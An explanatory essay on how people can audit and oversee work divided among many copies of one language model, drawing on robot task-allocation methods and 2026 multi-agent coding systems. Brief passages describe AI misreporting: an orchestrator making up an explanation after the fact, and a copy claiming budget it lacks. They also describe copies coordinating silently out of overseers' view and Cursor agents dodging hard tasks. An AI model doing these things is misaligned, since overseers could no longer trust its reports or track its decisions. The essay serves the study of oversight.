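# Oversight of collective decisions negotiated among many copies of one AI agent

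## What does it mean for copies of one AI to decide together who does what?

Task allocation means deciding which agent does which piece of work. Engineers have long studied it in teams of robots and software programs, and they usually wrote the rules for it themselves. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a company can now start many copies of one model on a single job, and the copies can divide the work by writing to one another in ordinary language, without any person choosing who does what. Oversight means that people can see what the copies are doing and can correct or stop it. People need records to do this, and they also need some idea of who made the decision, though it is strange to ask who decided when all the parties are copies of each other.

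### Models, copies and agents

A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies use the same weights, but each has its own context, which is the text available to it (including its instructions, the messages it has received and its work so far). A copy is an agent if it can act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages.

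According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), providers run several conversations on one processor at once, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California. A copy is therefore not the same thing as a machine. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes the probability of each possible next token, the software draws one of them, and the model runs again on the lengthened text.

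Copies with identical weights can therefore behave differently, most obviously because they read different things. One may have instructions to write code and another to look for faults in it, and after an hour each also has its own work in its context. Their computing budgets differ too, and a copy near its limit has reason to pass on work that a fresh copy would keep. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026, one handed its accumulated work to a better-resourced successor as its own budget ran down.

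Two copies with the same context can also diverge by chance, at any word, because the software draws tokens at random. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required looking things up in several documents, and ran each model ten times on each question. The most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, produced 4.2. Llama's runs diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, and a wrong early step tended to commit a run to a wrong path.

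Turning off random sampling does not remove all the differences between copies. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model that always took the most probable token received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but few services run that way. Agents can also vary for other reasons. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out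 that small differences in what a tool returns can make two runs of one agent diverge, even without random sampling. Rerunning the copies is therefore not a reliable way to find out why they divided a job as they did.

### Four ways to divide a job

Suppose a company wants to change how customers log in to its website and assigns the job to three copies of one model. The job has four parts: changing the code, writing tests for it, reviewing it for security faults, and updating the help page.

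A person can divide a task among the copies by naming each copy's part in its instructions. Anyone who wants to know why they divided it that way can then ask that person.

One copy, called an orchestrator, can assign work to the others. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, has a rule for this case. An orchestrating copy of Claude gives its subagents instructions, acting as a business customer or user would. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator doesn't have to follow any instructions in it. The copies therefore have a chain of command, even though they are all the same model.

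The copies can also negotiate. They post offers and objections on a message board (any shared store where agents leave messages for one another) until they stop objecting. No copy has the authority to decide, and the reasons for the outcome are spread across the three copies' contexts.

Finally, copies can divide work without exchanging messages. Each predicts what the others will do and chooses its own task to fit. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* argues that similar AI systems could coordinate this way, because each can treat what it expects a similar system to do as evidence of what it will do itself. But similarity can also prevent coordination. If three copies with the same context each expect the other two to take the tests and the review, all three start changing the code. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) cites earlier work on this "symmetry trap",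 in which reasoning about the others doesn't help because every copy makes the same prediction. The copies need some difference between them, such as a different number in each copy's instructions or the order in which they start.

Working systems can mix the four. A person may write the orchestrator's instructions, and the orchestrator may assign the coding and let the other copies decide among themselves who does the rest.

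### How a team of copies differs from other teams

An outsider can often guess why a human team divided its work as it did. The security specialist, for example, did the security review. Copies of one model have nearly equal ability, so ability explains almost nothing about how they divide work. The copies differ in their situations when they choose, such as which files each had already read or how much budget it had left. Those facts are lost when the job ends unless somebody stored them.

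Copies also tend to be wrong about the same things. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to estimation questions from 15 models. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. By a standard formula, the average of N answers whose errors correlate at ρ is only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Thirty answers from copies of one model are therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models to 1.65.

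In the experiment, teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors had been independent, with no common bias on each question, the reduction could have been 74 to 79%. The copies answered separately, so they had not misled one another, but they tended to miss each question in the same direction. Three rounds of debate made the answers within a team 93% less spread out but did not change the common error.

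Those models were fairly small. Stronger models do better individually, but teams of their copies improve much less. Beaumaster and Schrater used Hanabi, a card game in which players depend on each other's hints, and had models work out which of two hinting conventions each player followed. When there was evidence about a player, a single copy's error fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%; if their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers, and many times more reasoning per answer did not raise that number. When there was no evidence about a player, most copies chose the convention listed first. Copies dividing up work might likewise all choose the first task on a list.

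Mixing different AIs is only a partial remedy. Teams of different Claude models all failed together in 7.5% of cases, slightly less often than copies of Opus 5.5, although the models were individually less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so counting providers overstates how varied a group is. People also share errors. In forecasting data that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, where independence again predicts 0.15%. Copies and people therefore differ in degree, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Still, three copies are worth only 1.11 independent observers, so another copy adds little as a second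 opinion.

Copies differ more sharply from human employees in what happens after the job. A copy lasts only as long as its conversation or its budget, and its successor knows only what it left in writing. A name like "Reviewer 2" doesn't identify a particular copy, because it is a line in the instructions that the next copy can also be given. A warning works on an employee because the same person comes back the next day and remembers it. Shutting down a copy that has already finished its work doesn't affect the next one, which has the same weights. Retraining the model changes every future copy, whatever part its predecessors played.

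### Which thing is the AI?

When someone complains that "the AI" divided the work badly, "the AI" could refer to several things. Kulveit's essay takes its title from Pando, a grove in Utah of some 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that felling it leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is arguably one organism. Similarly, "the AI" may be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a model family that keeps its name and character through updates. It may also be the character itself, which a company could in principle recreate on other weights. Kulveit also considers a loose collective of all similarly trained AIs.

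Philosophers have mostly asked which of these could be a mind, or something like one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin lean towards the model as it runs in one conversation, so they count two individuals where Chalmers counts one if the provider switches models halfway through. Their reason is that the model stores internal results for each token and uses them for later tokens, which connects the steps of a conversation far more richly than the written text does. They are answering Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the text links one step to the next, and that this is too little for any lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views that give a role to the persona a model adopts,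 and they accept that there may be no single correct answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that ordinary users may recognise Claude by its behaviour without having settled any of these questions.

An auditor can examine what two copies share without settling whether they are one agent or two. Copies with the same weights probably have the same weaknesses. A shared message board or other memory lets them follow a common plan. If one copy starts from the other's context, it also starts from the other's view of the problem. Training that rewarded copies for their joint result may have taught them to cooperate. Copies can have some of these ties without the others. For example, a copy that reviews code may have the same weights as the copy that wrote it but never have seen the writer's reasoning.

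Kulveit suggests testing any safety argument against different notions of the individual. For example, a rule might require a different AI to review the code. A copy that reviews another copy's code satisfies this rule if the AI is the conversation, but breaks it if the AI is the weights. The law faces a similar problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that somebody can duplicate an agent together with its entire conversation, making it unclear which of the two is the original.

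### Reconstructing a decision and answering for it

The three copies in the login job negotiate on a message board. Copy A posts first, saying that it will make the change because it has read the login code, and that it will also do the security review because it will know the code best. Copy B, almost out of budget, takes the tests and writes three short ones. That leaves the help page for copy C, which has just started and has the largest budget. The new login works, the tests pass, and an engineer approves the result.

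The work was badly divided. The copy that wrote the code also reviewed it, the copy with the smallest budget did the testing, and the copy with the largest wrote a help page. The finished code doesn't show this, because it happened to contain no faults for a review to find. As Mehta notes, runs can reach the same answer by different sequences of actions, so a right answer is weak evidence about how an agent got there. On another job, the lack of an independent review could matter. In the coding teams of *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), working with several agents cut the rate of security faults by up to half. But once reviewers there had judged the code fit for use, they overlooked faults that the writing agent reintroduced in later rounds. Giving the review to C would have been better, though C could still have missed faults.

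The engineer could try to find out how the division came about through an audit, which means reconstructing and checking a decision from evidence. She would need the messages on the board, the budgets at the time, and each copy's transcript (the stored record of what it read, reasoned, did and received back). From these she might link the lack of an independent review to A's first post and to the silence of the other two. Linking a failure to the agent and step that caused it is called attribution.

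Accountability for the division of work is an obligation to explain the decision and bear its consequences, and it doesn't depend on whether the decision can be audited. The engineer may prove that A's post was the cause but find that A stopped running on Tuesday and can no longer answer for it. Even without an audit, someone else may be accountable. Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude" and says that businesses building on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms. Either could answer for a faulty login without knowing how three copies had divided the work. Oversight is different from both auditing and accountability because it requires that a person could have read A's post in time and given the review to C.

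One reader of Kulveit's essay commented that if individuality breaks down for AI systems, moral thinking might have to shift from assigning blame to designing systems that produce better outcomes. That makes sense, but the people who design those systems can still be held responsible for their choices, such as letting the copies settle the security review among themselves or setting B's budget.

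## What does robotics teach about dividing tasks, and what record does each method leave?

Engineers have written rules for dividing work among machines since at least 1980, first for networks of computers and later for teams of robots. In some methods one computer assigns all the tasks, and in others each robot decides alone which tasks to take. Depending on the method, an auditor who later asks why a robot got a task may find a complete calculation, scattered messages or almost nothing.

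### The assignment problem

Roboticists call the subject multi-robot task allocation. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) sorted its problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can need several robots, and whether the team knows enough about later tasks to plan ahead or can only assign current ones. Computers can quickly find an exact solution to the simplest case, in which each robot does one task, each task needs one robot and nobody plans ahead. Once tasks need groups of robots or a schedule, exact solutions soon take too long to compute, so engineers use approximations.

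Every method needs a way to compare robots. Gerkey and Matarić use a single number, utility, which is the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost. A robot that would map a building with quality 20 at cost 10 is as good a choice as one with quality 15 and cost 5. They warn that leaving out a factor that matters to the team's performance can be harmful or even catastrophic.

The login job from the previous section shows how that can happen. A utility figure for each copy and task could include how well the copy knew the code and how much budget it had, but not the rule that the reviewer should be someone other than the writer, because that rule concerns two assignments together. Gerkey and Matarić assumed that tasks are independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends their scheme to tasks that constrain each other, as the login team's did.

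For independent tasks, the simplest case is known as the assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of having robot i do task j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while each robot gets exactly one task (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every i) and each task gets exactly one robot (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every j). Suppose three robots have these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
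|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Robot B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Robot C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Of the six possible assignments, the one with the lowest total gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B and task 3 to C, for 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. The others total 13, 15, 17, 17 and 22. A doesn't get task 1, although it is the robot best suited to it, because B would then have to take a task that suits it badly. With ten robots there are over 3.6 million assignments, so computers use procedures that find the best one without listing them all. Gerkey and Matarić programmed the best known of these, the Hungarian method, and solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

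A central solver leaves an auditor the table of costs and the program, which she can rerun. She can also check the answer without trusting the program, by adding 2 to every robot's cost for task 1. Task 2 is then A's lowest-cost task at 3, task 1 is B's at 5, and task 3 is C's at 4. Each robot is assigned its lowest-cost task, so no other assignment can have a lower total. The change raises the total of all six possible assignments by 2, so the chosen one also had the lowest total before it. Any best assignment can be checked this way with suitable additions to the task costs, though two tasks may then tie for a robot's lowest cost.

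The check verifies the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the costs. If a faulty sensor reported A's cost for task 2 as 3 when it was really 30, the solver would still return the same assignment, and the auditor's check would approve it.

### Announcements, bids and awards

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a way for computers to hand out tasks with no central controller. A computer with a task to give away becomes the task's manager, and the computer that takes it on becomes the contractor. Smith illustrated the method with a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area.

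In his example, computer 25 needs sensor data. It broadcasts an announcement with a contract number, a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in a certain area), the facts a bid should contain, and a deadline. The computers with sensors compare the announcements and rank the nearest manager's first. Just before that manager's deadline, computer 42 sends a bid with its position and its three sensors. Computer 25 ranks the bids and sends 42 an award with instructions to use two of the three. Computer 42 then does the work and reports the results. A contractor can also split up its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager for them.

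The messages have fixed fields, so an auditor who has all of them can see who was eligible, who bid and what each bidder offered. But several of the choices Smith made to keep traffic low also make the record less complete. No central registry stores the contracts, although an earlier system had one. Managers don't tell losing bidders that they lost. A manager can award a contract as soon as one bid is good enough, so a better bid that arrives later has no effect. A manager and its contractor can also use a private shorthand that other computers don't understand.

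A missing bid is especially hard to interpret, because the computer may be busy, be ineligible or have ranked the task low. Smith therefore let managers demand an immediate reply that states which of these applies. Managers can also assign a task to a particular computer without inviting bids, and a computer that refuses must give its reason in a field of the reply. A similar rule in the login job would have made copies B and C state why they weren't taking the security review.

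A simple way to use bids is to auction the tasks one after another and award each to the lowest bidder. In the three-robot example, A wins task 1 with a bid of 2 against 3 and 6. C then wins task 2 with a bid of 5 against B's 7, and B is left with task 3, for which it bids 8. The total is 15, which is 50% more than the best assignment, but the bids fully explain every award.

The result depended on the order of the auctions. If task 2 comes first, A wins it, and the team ends up with the best assignment whichever task comes next. Of the six possible orders, three lead to a cost of 10, two to 13, and only the order 1, 2, 3 leads to 15. An auditor would therefore need to know who set the order and why. She also couldn't work out the better assignment from the bids alone. A was already busy when task 2 came up, so it never made the bid of 3 that would have shown the saving, and C never bid on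 task 3.

Gerkey and Matarić's system, MURDOCH, gave each new task to the fittest available robot. They report that such a system always achieves at least a third of the best possible utility. No rule can guarantee more if tasks arrive unpredictably and robots can't swap them afterwards. Other auctions reach an optimal assignment by adjusting the prices of all tasks together until no two robots bid for the same one. The surcharge of 2 on task 1 is a price of this kind.

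### Agreement without an auctioneer

Robots can also run an auction among themselves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each robot builds a list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that would raise its own score the most. It tells its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. A robot that learns of a higher bid on one of its tasks drops that task and everything it added later, because it valued the later tasks on the assumption that it would do the earlier one. It then refills its bundle. The rounds continue until all robots agree on the winners. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, the robots always reach agreement and never give the same task to two of them.

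The same three robots now each hold one task at a time and score each task as 10 minus its cost. A and B both begin with task 1, and C begins with task 3. A's score of 8 for task 1 beats B's 7, so B drops it and takes task 2. The final assignment costs 13. At the end, all three robots store the same list of winners and winning bids, but the list doesn't show that B first tried to get task 1. To find out why B has a task it does so badly, an auditor needs the messages and their order. Robots receive the same bid at different times, so she has to combine their three histories into one graph of what information each robot had when it chose.

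### Thresholds and random draws

Ants and wasps divide work without bidding at all. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) modelled this by giving each insect a fixed threshold for each task. An insect with a low threshold starts work when the need is still small, and one with a high threshold waits until the need is greater. Engineers have adapted the rule for robot swarms. If s is the strength of the signal that a task needs doing and θ is the robot's threshold, the robot takes up the task with probability

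s² / (s² + θ²)

A robot with a threshold of 500 has about a 4% chance of taking a task when the signal is 100, a 50% chance when it is 500, and an 80% chance when it is 1,000. Suppose three identical robots each notice a signal equal to their threshold. There is a three in eight chance that exactly one takes the task, a one in eight chance that none does, and a one in two chance that two or three start on it together.

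Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let the thresholds change with experience. An insect's threshold for a task falls when it does the task and rises when it doesn't. They simulated five insects that all started with a threshold of 500 for each of two tasks. Three came to specialize in the first task and two in the second. An observer could not have predicted from the insects' starting state which task each would take up. Small differences first arose from a random term in the model, which represented slight variations in local conditions, and the changing thresholds then amplified them.

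In this model too, the division of tasks depends on the colony's history. In a simulated colony of 100, Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. If the specialists were away for more than about 1,700 time steps, other insects began to take over their work. After about 3,700 steps, the replacements tended to keep the job even when the specialists returned. An auditor who saw only the present thresholds would not know that a past absence had produced them.

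In a threshold system, an auditor can recover the rule, and she can also recover the signals, thresholds and random draws if the robots stored them. With all of these she can calculate why robot 17 started to clean the floor at noon, but the last step of the explanation is that a random number came out below 0.5. No robot compared itself with any other. According to *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems*, engineers still like such methods because robots that rely only on local sensing keep working when some of them fail, and more robots can join easily. However, these systems are hard to analyse and therefore hard to design. The paper models mathematically how robots choose between two types of task. Such a model can help predict how a group will divide, but that prediction does not explain what one robot did.

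### What decides between identical robots

Now suppose that robots A, B and C have the same abilities, location and battery charge, so each would do tasks 1, 2 and 3 at costs of 3, 5 and 4. All six possible assignments have a total cost of 12, but a solver still returns only one, perhaps giving A task 1, B task 2 and C task 3. The auditor can prove that no assignment has a lower total, but the same proof works for the other five. The costs therefore don't explain why B got the task with the highest cost. Only the tie-breaking rule explains that, and if the rule goes by the robots' labels, relabeling the robots changes who does what.

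Each method breaks ties in its own way, so the evidence lies in different places:

| Method | What can settle a tie | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Central solver | The order of the robots in the cost table | The input file and the version of the solver |
| Contract net | Which acceptable bid arrived first | The arrival times at the manager |
| One-by-one auction | A rule such as "lowest number wins" | The auctioneer's program |
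| Consensus-based bundle algorithm | A ranking of robot numbers that all robots share | The program on every robot |
| Response thresholds | A random draw | The stored draws, or the starting value of the random number generator |

Engineers seldom think of these details as decisions. Someone may have sorted the cost table alphabetically for convenience, but among identical robots that order determines which robot does which task. This can matter when the assignment repeats, because a rule that always gives the worst task to the lowest-numbered robot will wear down the same robot every day.

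Copies of a language model come close to this case, since they differ mainly in what they have read and in their remaining budgets. If the system stores these differences and its rule uses them, an auditor can again explain the outcome by the costs. In the login job, a cost that rose as a copy's budget ran down would have kept B from getting the tests. But if nobody stored the budgets, an auditor can't tell whether the outcome depended on a real difference or an arbitrary one.

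### Explaining an allocation to the people it affects

People who work under an allocation often don't know what it depends on. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 14 people each worked with a robot arm to assemble pictures from coloured pieces. In one condition, a program assigned every piece based on the order in which pieces had to be placed and how close each was to the person's hand. Only 31% of participants could name these two factors afterwards, and 38% said they could not understand the basis of the allocation. In the other condition, people chose their own pieces and told the robot their preferences aloud. All of them recognised that their requests had influenced the robot, and they were less frustrated. The one participant who preferred the first condition trusted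 the program to be efficient without knowing how it worked.

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, designed a program that divides tasks among people and can answer complaints about the result. Using accurate information about how burdensome each task truly is for each person, it simulates a negotiation in which the members take turns proposing a division and the others accept or refuse. It works backwards from the last possible offer to find a division that no member could improve on by holding out. A person who finds the result unfair can suggest another division. The program then shows a negotiation tree, a diagram of the refusals and counter-offers that would follow the suggestion. The tree always ends in a division that is no better for that person than the original.

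In the first of two user studies, 38 students imagined themselves as a sous-chef who shares three kitchen tasks with a chef, and as a senior student who shares five tasks of a class project. Most called the program's division fair. Those who preferred another division rated three explanations from 1 to 5: the tree, a bare statement that the others would refuse, and a list of everybody's costs for every possible division. For the kitchen, the tree and the list both scored 4 for how convincing they were, and the statement scored 2.33. For the project, which had more tasks, the tree scored 4.4, the list 3.4 and the statement 2.8. But the tree was also the hardest to understand for the project, scoring 3.8 for clarity while the other two scored 4.2 and 4.4.

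The second study gave 40 graduate students a paper to divide between two researchers and showed those who objected only the tree. They found it understandable and moderately convincing. In both studies, only the minority who had objected gave opinions of the tree, and none of them had to do the tasks.

Zahedi and colleagues also simulated how long the explanations would be. With two people and five projects, an explanation tree could have had 31 steps, but none had more than eight. Trees were longer when people underestimated their colleagues' costs, because they saw more ways they seemed to deserve better. People who overestimated those costs often had no complaint.

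A negotiation tree justifies an allocation, but the negotiation it shows never took place. An auditor of copies that really did negotiate needs the messages they exchanged, and a convincing tree could mislead her if she mistook it for a record of what happened. A tree also depends on the order in which the simulated members make their offers. If their costs were identical, that order could determine who got the hardest task.

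An explanation can help people find mistakes in a solver's inputs, which checking its arithmetic cannot do. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) let users ask why a particular robot had not been given a particular task. The program gave the robot that task, worked out new schedules and routes, and described the main differences in plain language, along with the robots' relevant abilities. In the study, 22 people examined six rescue plans for four robots and seven tasks. Four of the plans were based on specifications with five planted errors each, such as a wrong speed. People given these explanations corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for people given an older kind of explanation that showed the differences in a table.

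Even so, three quarters of the faulty plans in the better group still contained an error when people had finished. After using the explanations, participants also judged correctly whether the specification was valid in only 18.2% of cases with the new method and 22.7% with the old one. An engineer who can question an allocation and repair parts of it may still not know whether the whole allocation is sound.

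Explanation is harder when robots have learned their behaviour by trial and error and nobody wrote a cost formula. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of rescue teams in which each agent acts on its own. When an explanation combined information from several agents and marked which conditions were uncertain, people correctly answered more questions about when a task would happen, why it had not happened and what could come next. The comparison explanations drew on single agents and could omit tasks that the agents shared, a gap that one agent's log would also have.

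*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) describes experiments on swarms that learn their behavior. The researchers place a virtual agent, which the real agents can't see, at different positions and calculate how a trained agent would respond to it. They also retrain the swarm without certain inputs to find out which ones it needs. These tests reveal general tendencies, but an auditor would still need the data from the day in question to explain a particular event. *Temperament Engineering* (2026) instead proposes giving each robot a readable setting from the start, such as "boldness = 0.2", which an operator can use to predict roughly how the robot will weigh risks against rewards.

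*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, calls for tamper-proof records that let investigators reconstruct a swarm's decisions. It also warns that explanations create a false impression of openness if nobody reviews them and nobody can correct the decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) imagines an earthquake in which robots and drones have set roles. When something goes wrong, a supervisor questions the operator and the drone, and learns that the drone's battery check had ignored the temperature. Another inquiry leads back to a maintenance schedule that someone had cut so that drones could fly more mapping missions. Even a complete record of bids and awards would not have included either cause.

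### Bids in ordinary language

A robot computes its bid from a fixed formula, so an auditor who has the formula, the robot's position and its battery level can recompute the bid to check it. In the login job, copy A's bid was a sentence saying it would do the security review because it would know the code best. The auditor has no formula for checking that sentence, and if she runs the copy again, it may write something else.

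The sentence may also be wrong. A copy can write that it has enough budget for the tests and then run out halfway. Robots make bad estimates too, which Gerkey and Matarić expected because sensors are noisy and surroundings change. But a robot's estimate is of something engineers can measure, such as the energy a journey takes, whereas "I know this code best" has no agreed measure. When two copies are equally able, one may also get the task just because it happened to write a more confident offer, and this can go unnoticed whether the copies claim work from a shared task list or argue on a message board.

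Engineers can reduce the problem by converting language into numbers. In the experiment by Merlo and colleagues, the language model GPT-5.1 turned each spoken request into one of three values per task: 0.01 if the person wanted the robot to do it, 100 if the person wanted to do it, and 1 if the person had no preference. The software multiplied this value by the other costs, and set all the preference values to 1 if the model returned anything else. The model interpreted every request in the study correctly, but the check only catches values that aren't on the list. If the model had confused "I'll do the red piece" with "you do the red piece", it would have returned 0.01, and the check would have accepted it. An auditor needs separate evidence for a copy's claim about its own ability, such as its actual budget or its results on earlier tasks of the same kind.

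## How do copies of a language model divide work in current systems?

Developers in 2026 mostly use four designs for teams of language-model agents. An orchestrator assigns the parts of a job, agents claim them from a shared list, a formula passes each part from one agent to another, or agents choose their own roles as they go. In each design, the harness, which is the ordinary software that starts the agents and carries their messages, can record which agent did what, but it's harder to find out why that agent did it.

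### One agent assigns the work

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to subagents. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, also works this way. In one example, a programmer submits a code change. The orchestrator sends one subagent to look for security faults and others to check the tests, style and architecture. Each subagent works in its own context and returns a short report, and the orchestrator combines the reports into one review. Because the orchestrator makes all the assignments, an auditor can look for the reasons for them in a single transcript.

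The subagents' findings are harder to recover. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects the architecture check, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and tell the subagent doing that check. Anthropic warns that summaries often leave out critical details after several such handoffs.

The research feature in Anthropic's Claude app has the same structure. A lead agent plans how to answer a question and creates subagents that search for different parts of the answer at the same time. The lead agent also saves its plan to memory, according to Anthropic passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The saved plan is useful evidence for an auditor because the agent wrote it before it had any results. If the auditor asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent could make one up to fit the outcome.

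An orchestrator doesn't need to give reasons for its assignments. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, defines the creation of a subagent by four settings: role, model, tools and local context. A harness could store all four for every subagent without recording why the orchestrator chose them.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained its orchestrator to divide work among subagents. The company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea to an employee who wanted Kimi to collect stock market news. After writing a hundred lines of if-then rules, she realised that she was programming a multi-agent system by hand. The company instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error for a reward. According to its *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the company trained only the orchestrator, which it compares to a football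 coach whose players are the subagents.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes one of Moonshot AI's training measures, which penalises an orchestrator for creating extra subagents that don't get the job done faster. The K2.5 model could direct up to 100 subagents and K2.6 up to 300. Moonshot's *Agent Swarm* gives the same limit as K2.6 for the current version, which runs on Kimi K3.

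An auditor could have read the employee's if-then rules and found the line that made an assignment. A trained orchestrator's habits are instead stored in its weights. Its transcript may contain a reason for using forty subagents instead of ten, but the orchestrator may have chosen that number because similar choices earned rewards in training.

Roles can also change during a job. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to 16 subagents, the harness gives a subagent a new role, instructions and tools with each task. A subagent that finishes a task keeps its transcript and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. An auditor checking whether a reviewer was independent would therefore need to know what else that subagent had done.

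### A shared list with locks

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked without an orchestrator in early 2026 to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Each copy chooses its own task, such as adding support for "if" statements, and claims it by putting a small text file named after the task, called a lock, in a shared folder. If a second copy tries to claim the same task, the version-control software git rejects the claim, and the second copy has to choose another. The first copy does the work, merges it with the others' changes, uploads the result and removes the lock. The harness then starts a new session, whose only record of earlier sessions is what they left in the project's files.

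Each copy decides for itself what to claim, and if two copies try to claim the same task, the lock lets only one have it. Git's history shows which copy claimed each task and when, and Carlini notes that anyone can read it, but the locks don't record why a copy chose a task. Carlini reports that the copies usually took the "next most obvious" problem, so an auditor who wanted a more specific reason would have to look in the session's own log.

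The copies produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The method worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each copy could work on a different one. It stopped working when the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect one huge test. In an example of the symmetry trap, all 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

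Carlini got the copies unstuck by changing the test so that an established compiler handled most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler handled only a random remainder. Different copies then ran into different bugs, so chance helped determine which copy fixed which bug, as in the robots' threshold systems.

Claude Code has a similar option called agent teams, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes as experimental and off by default. According to snowan's *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works*, each task has its own file. To get work, a copy looks for a task that no copy has started and that isn't waiting for another task. It claims the task by writing a new status and its own name in the file while holding a lock. If another copy has already claimed the task, it tries the next one. The file records which copy claimed the task, but not why it chose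 that task.

### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried giving all the agents in a team equal status, then abandoned the approach. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the agents used one shared file to claim tasks and see what the others were doing. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

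The engineers then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for the project as a whole.

After several redesigns, Cursor settled on a system of planners and workers. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a root planner divides the project into tasks and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which divide them further. A worker picks up a task, does it in its own copy of the code, and writes a note covering what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The system sends this note to the planner that created the task. That planner has the reason for the task but no record of which worker took it, and the worker has no information about the larger plan. Because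 planners and workers don't choose each other, no agent has a reason why a task went to one worker rather than another.

Cursor's engineers stored every message, action and command output with a timestamp so they could replay sessions. They also used their own AI product to search the logs for patterns. In one week-long run, the agents used tools ten million times and submitted up to 1,000 code changes an hour.

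A later version also records some of the agents' reasons. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a problem in which two planners gave the same component conflicting designs. Planners now record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision must cite the relevant document. An agent that changes core code outside its own task leaves a comment explaining why, so that other agents can adapt. An auditor could also use these records, though they mostly explain the design rather than the division of labour.

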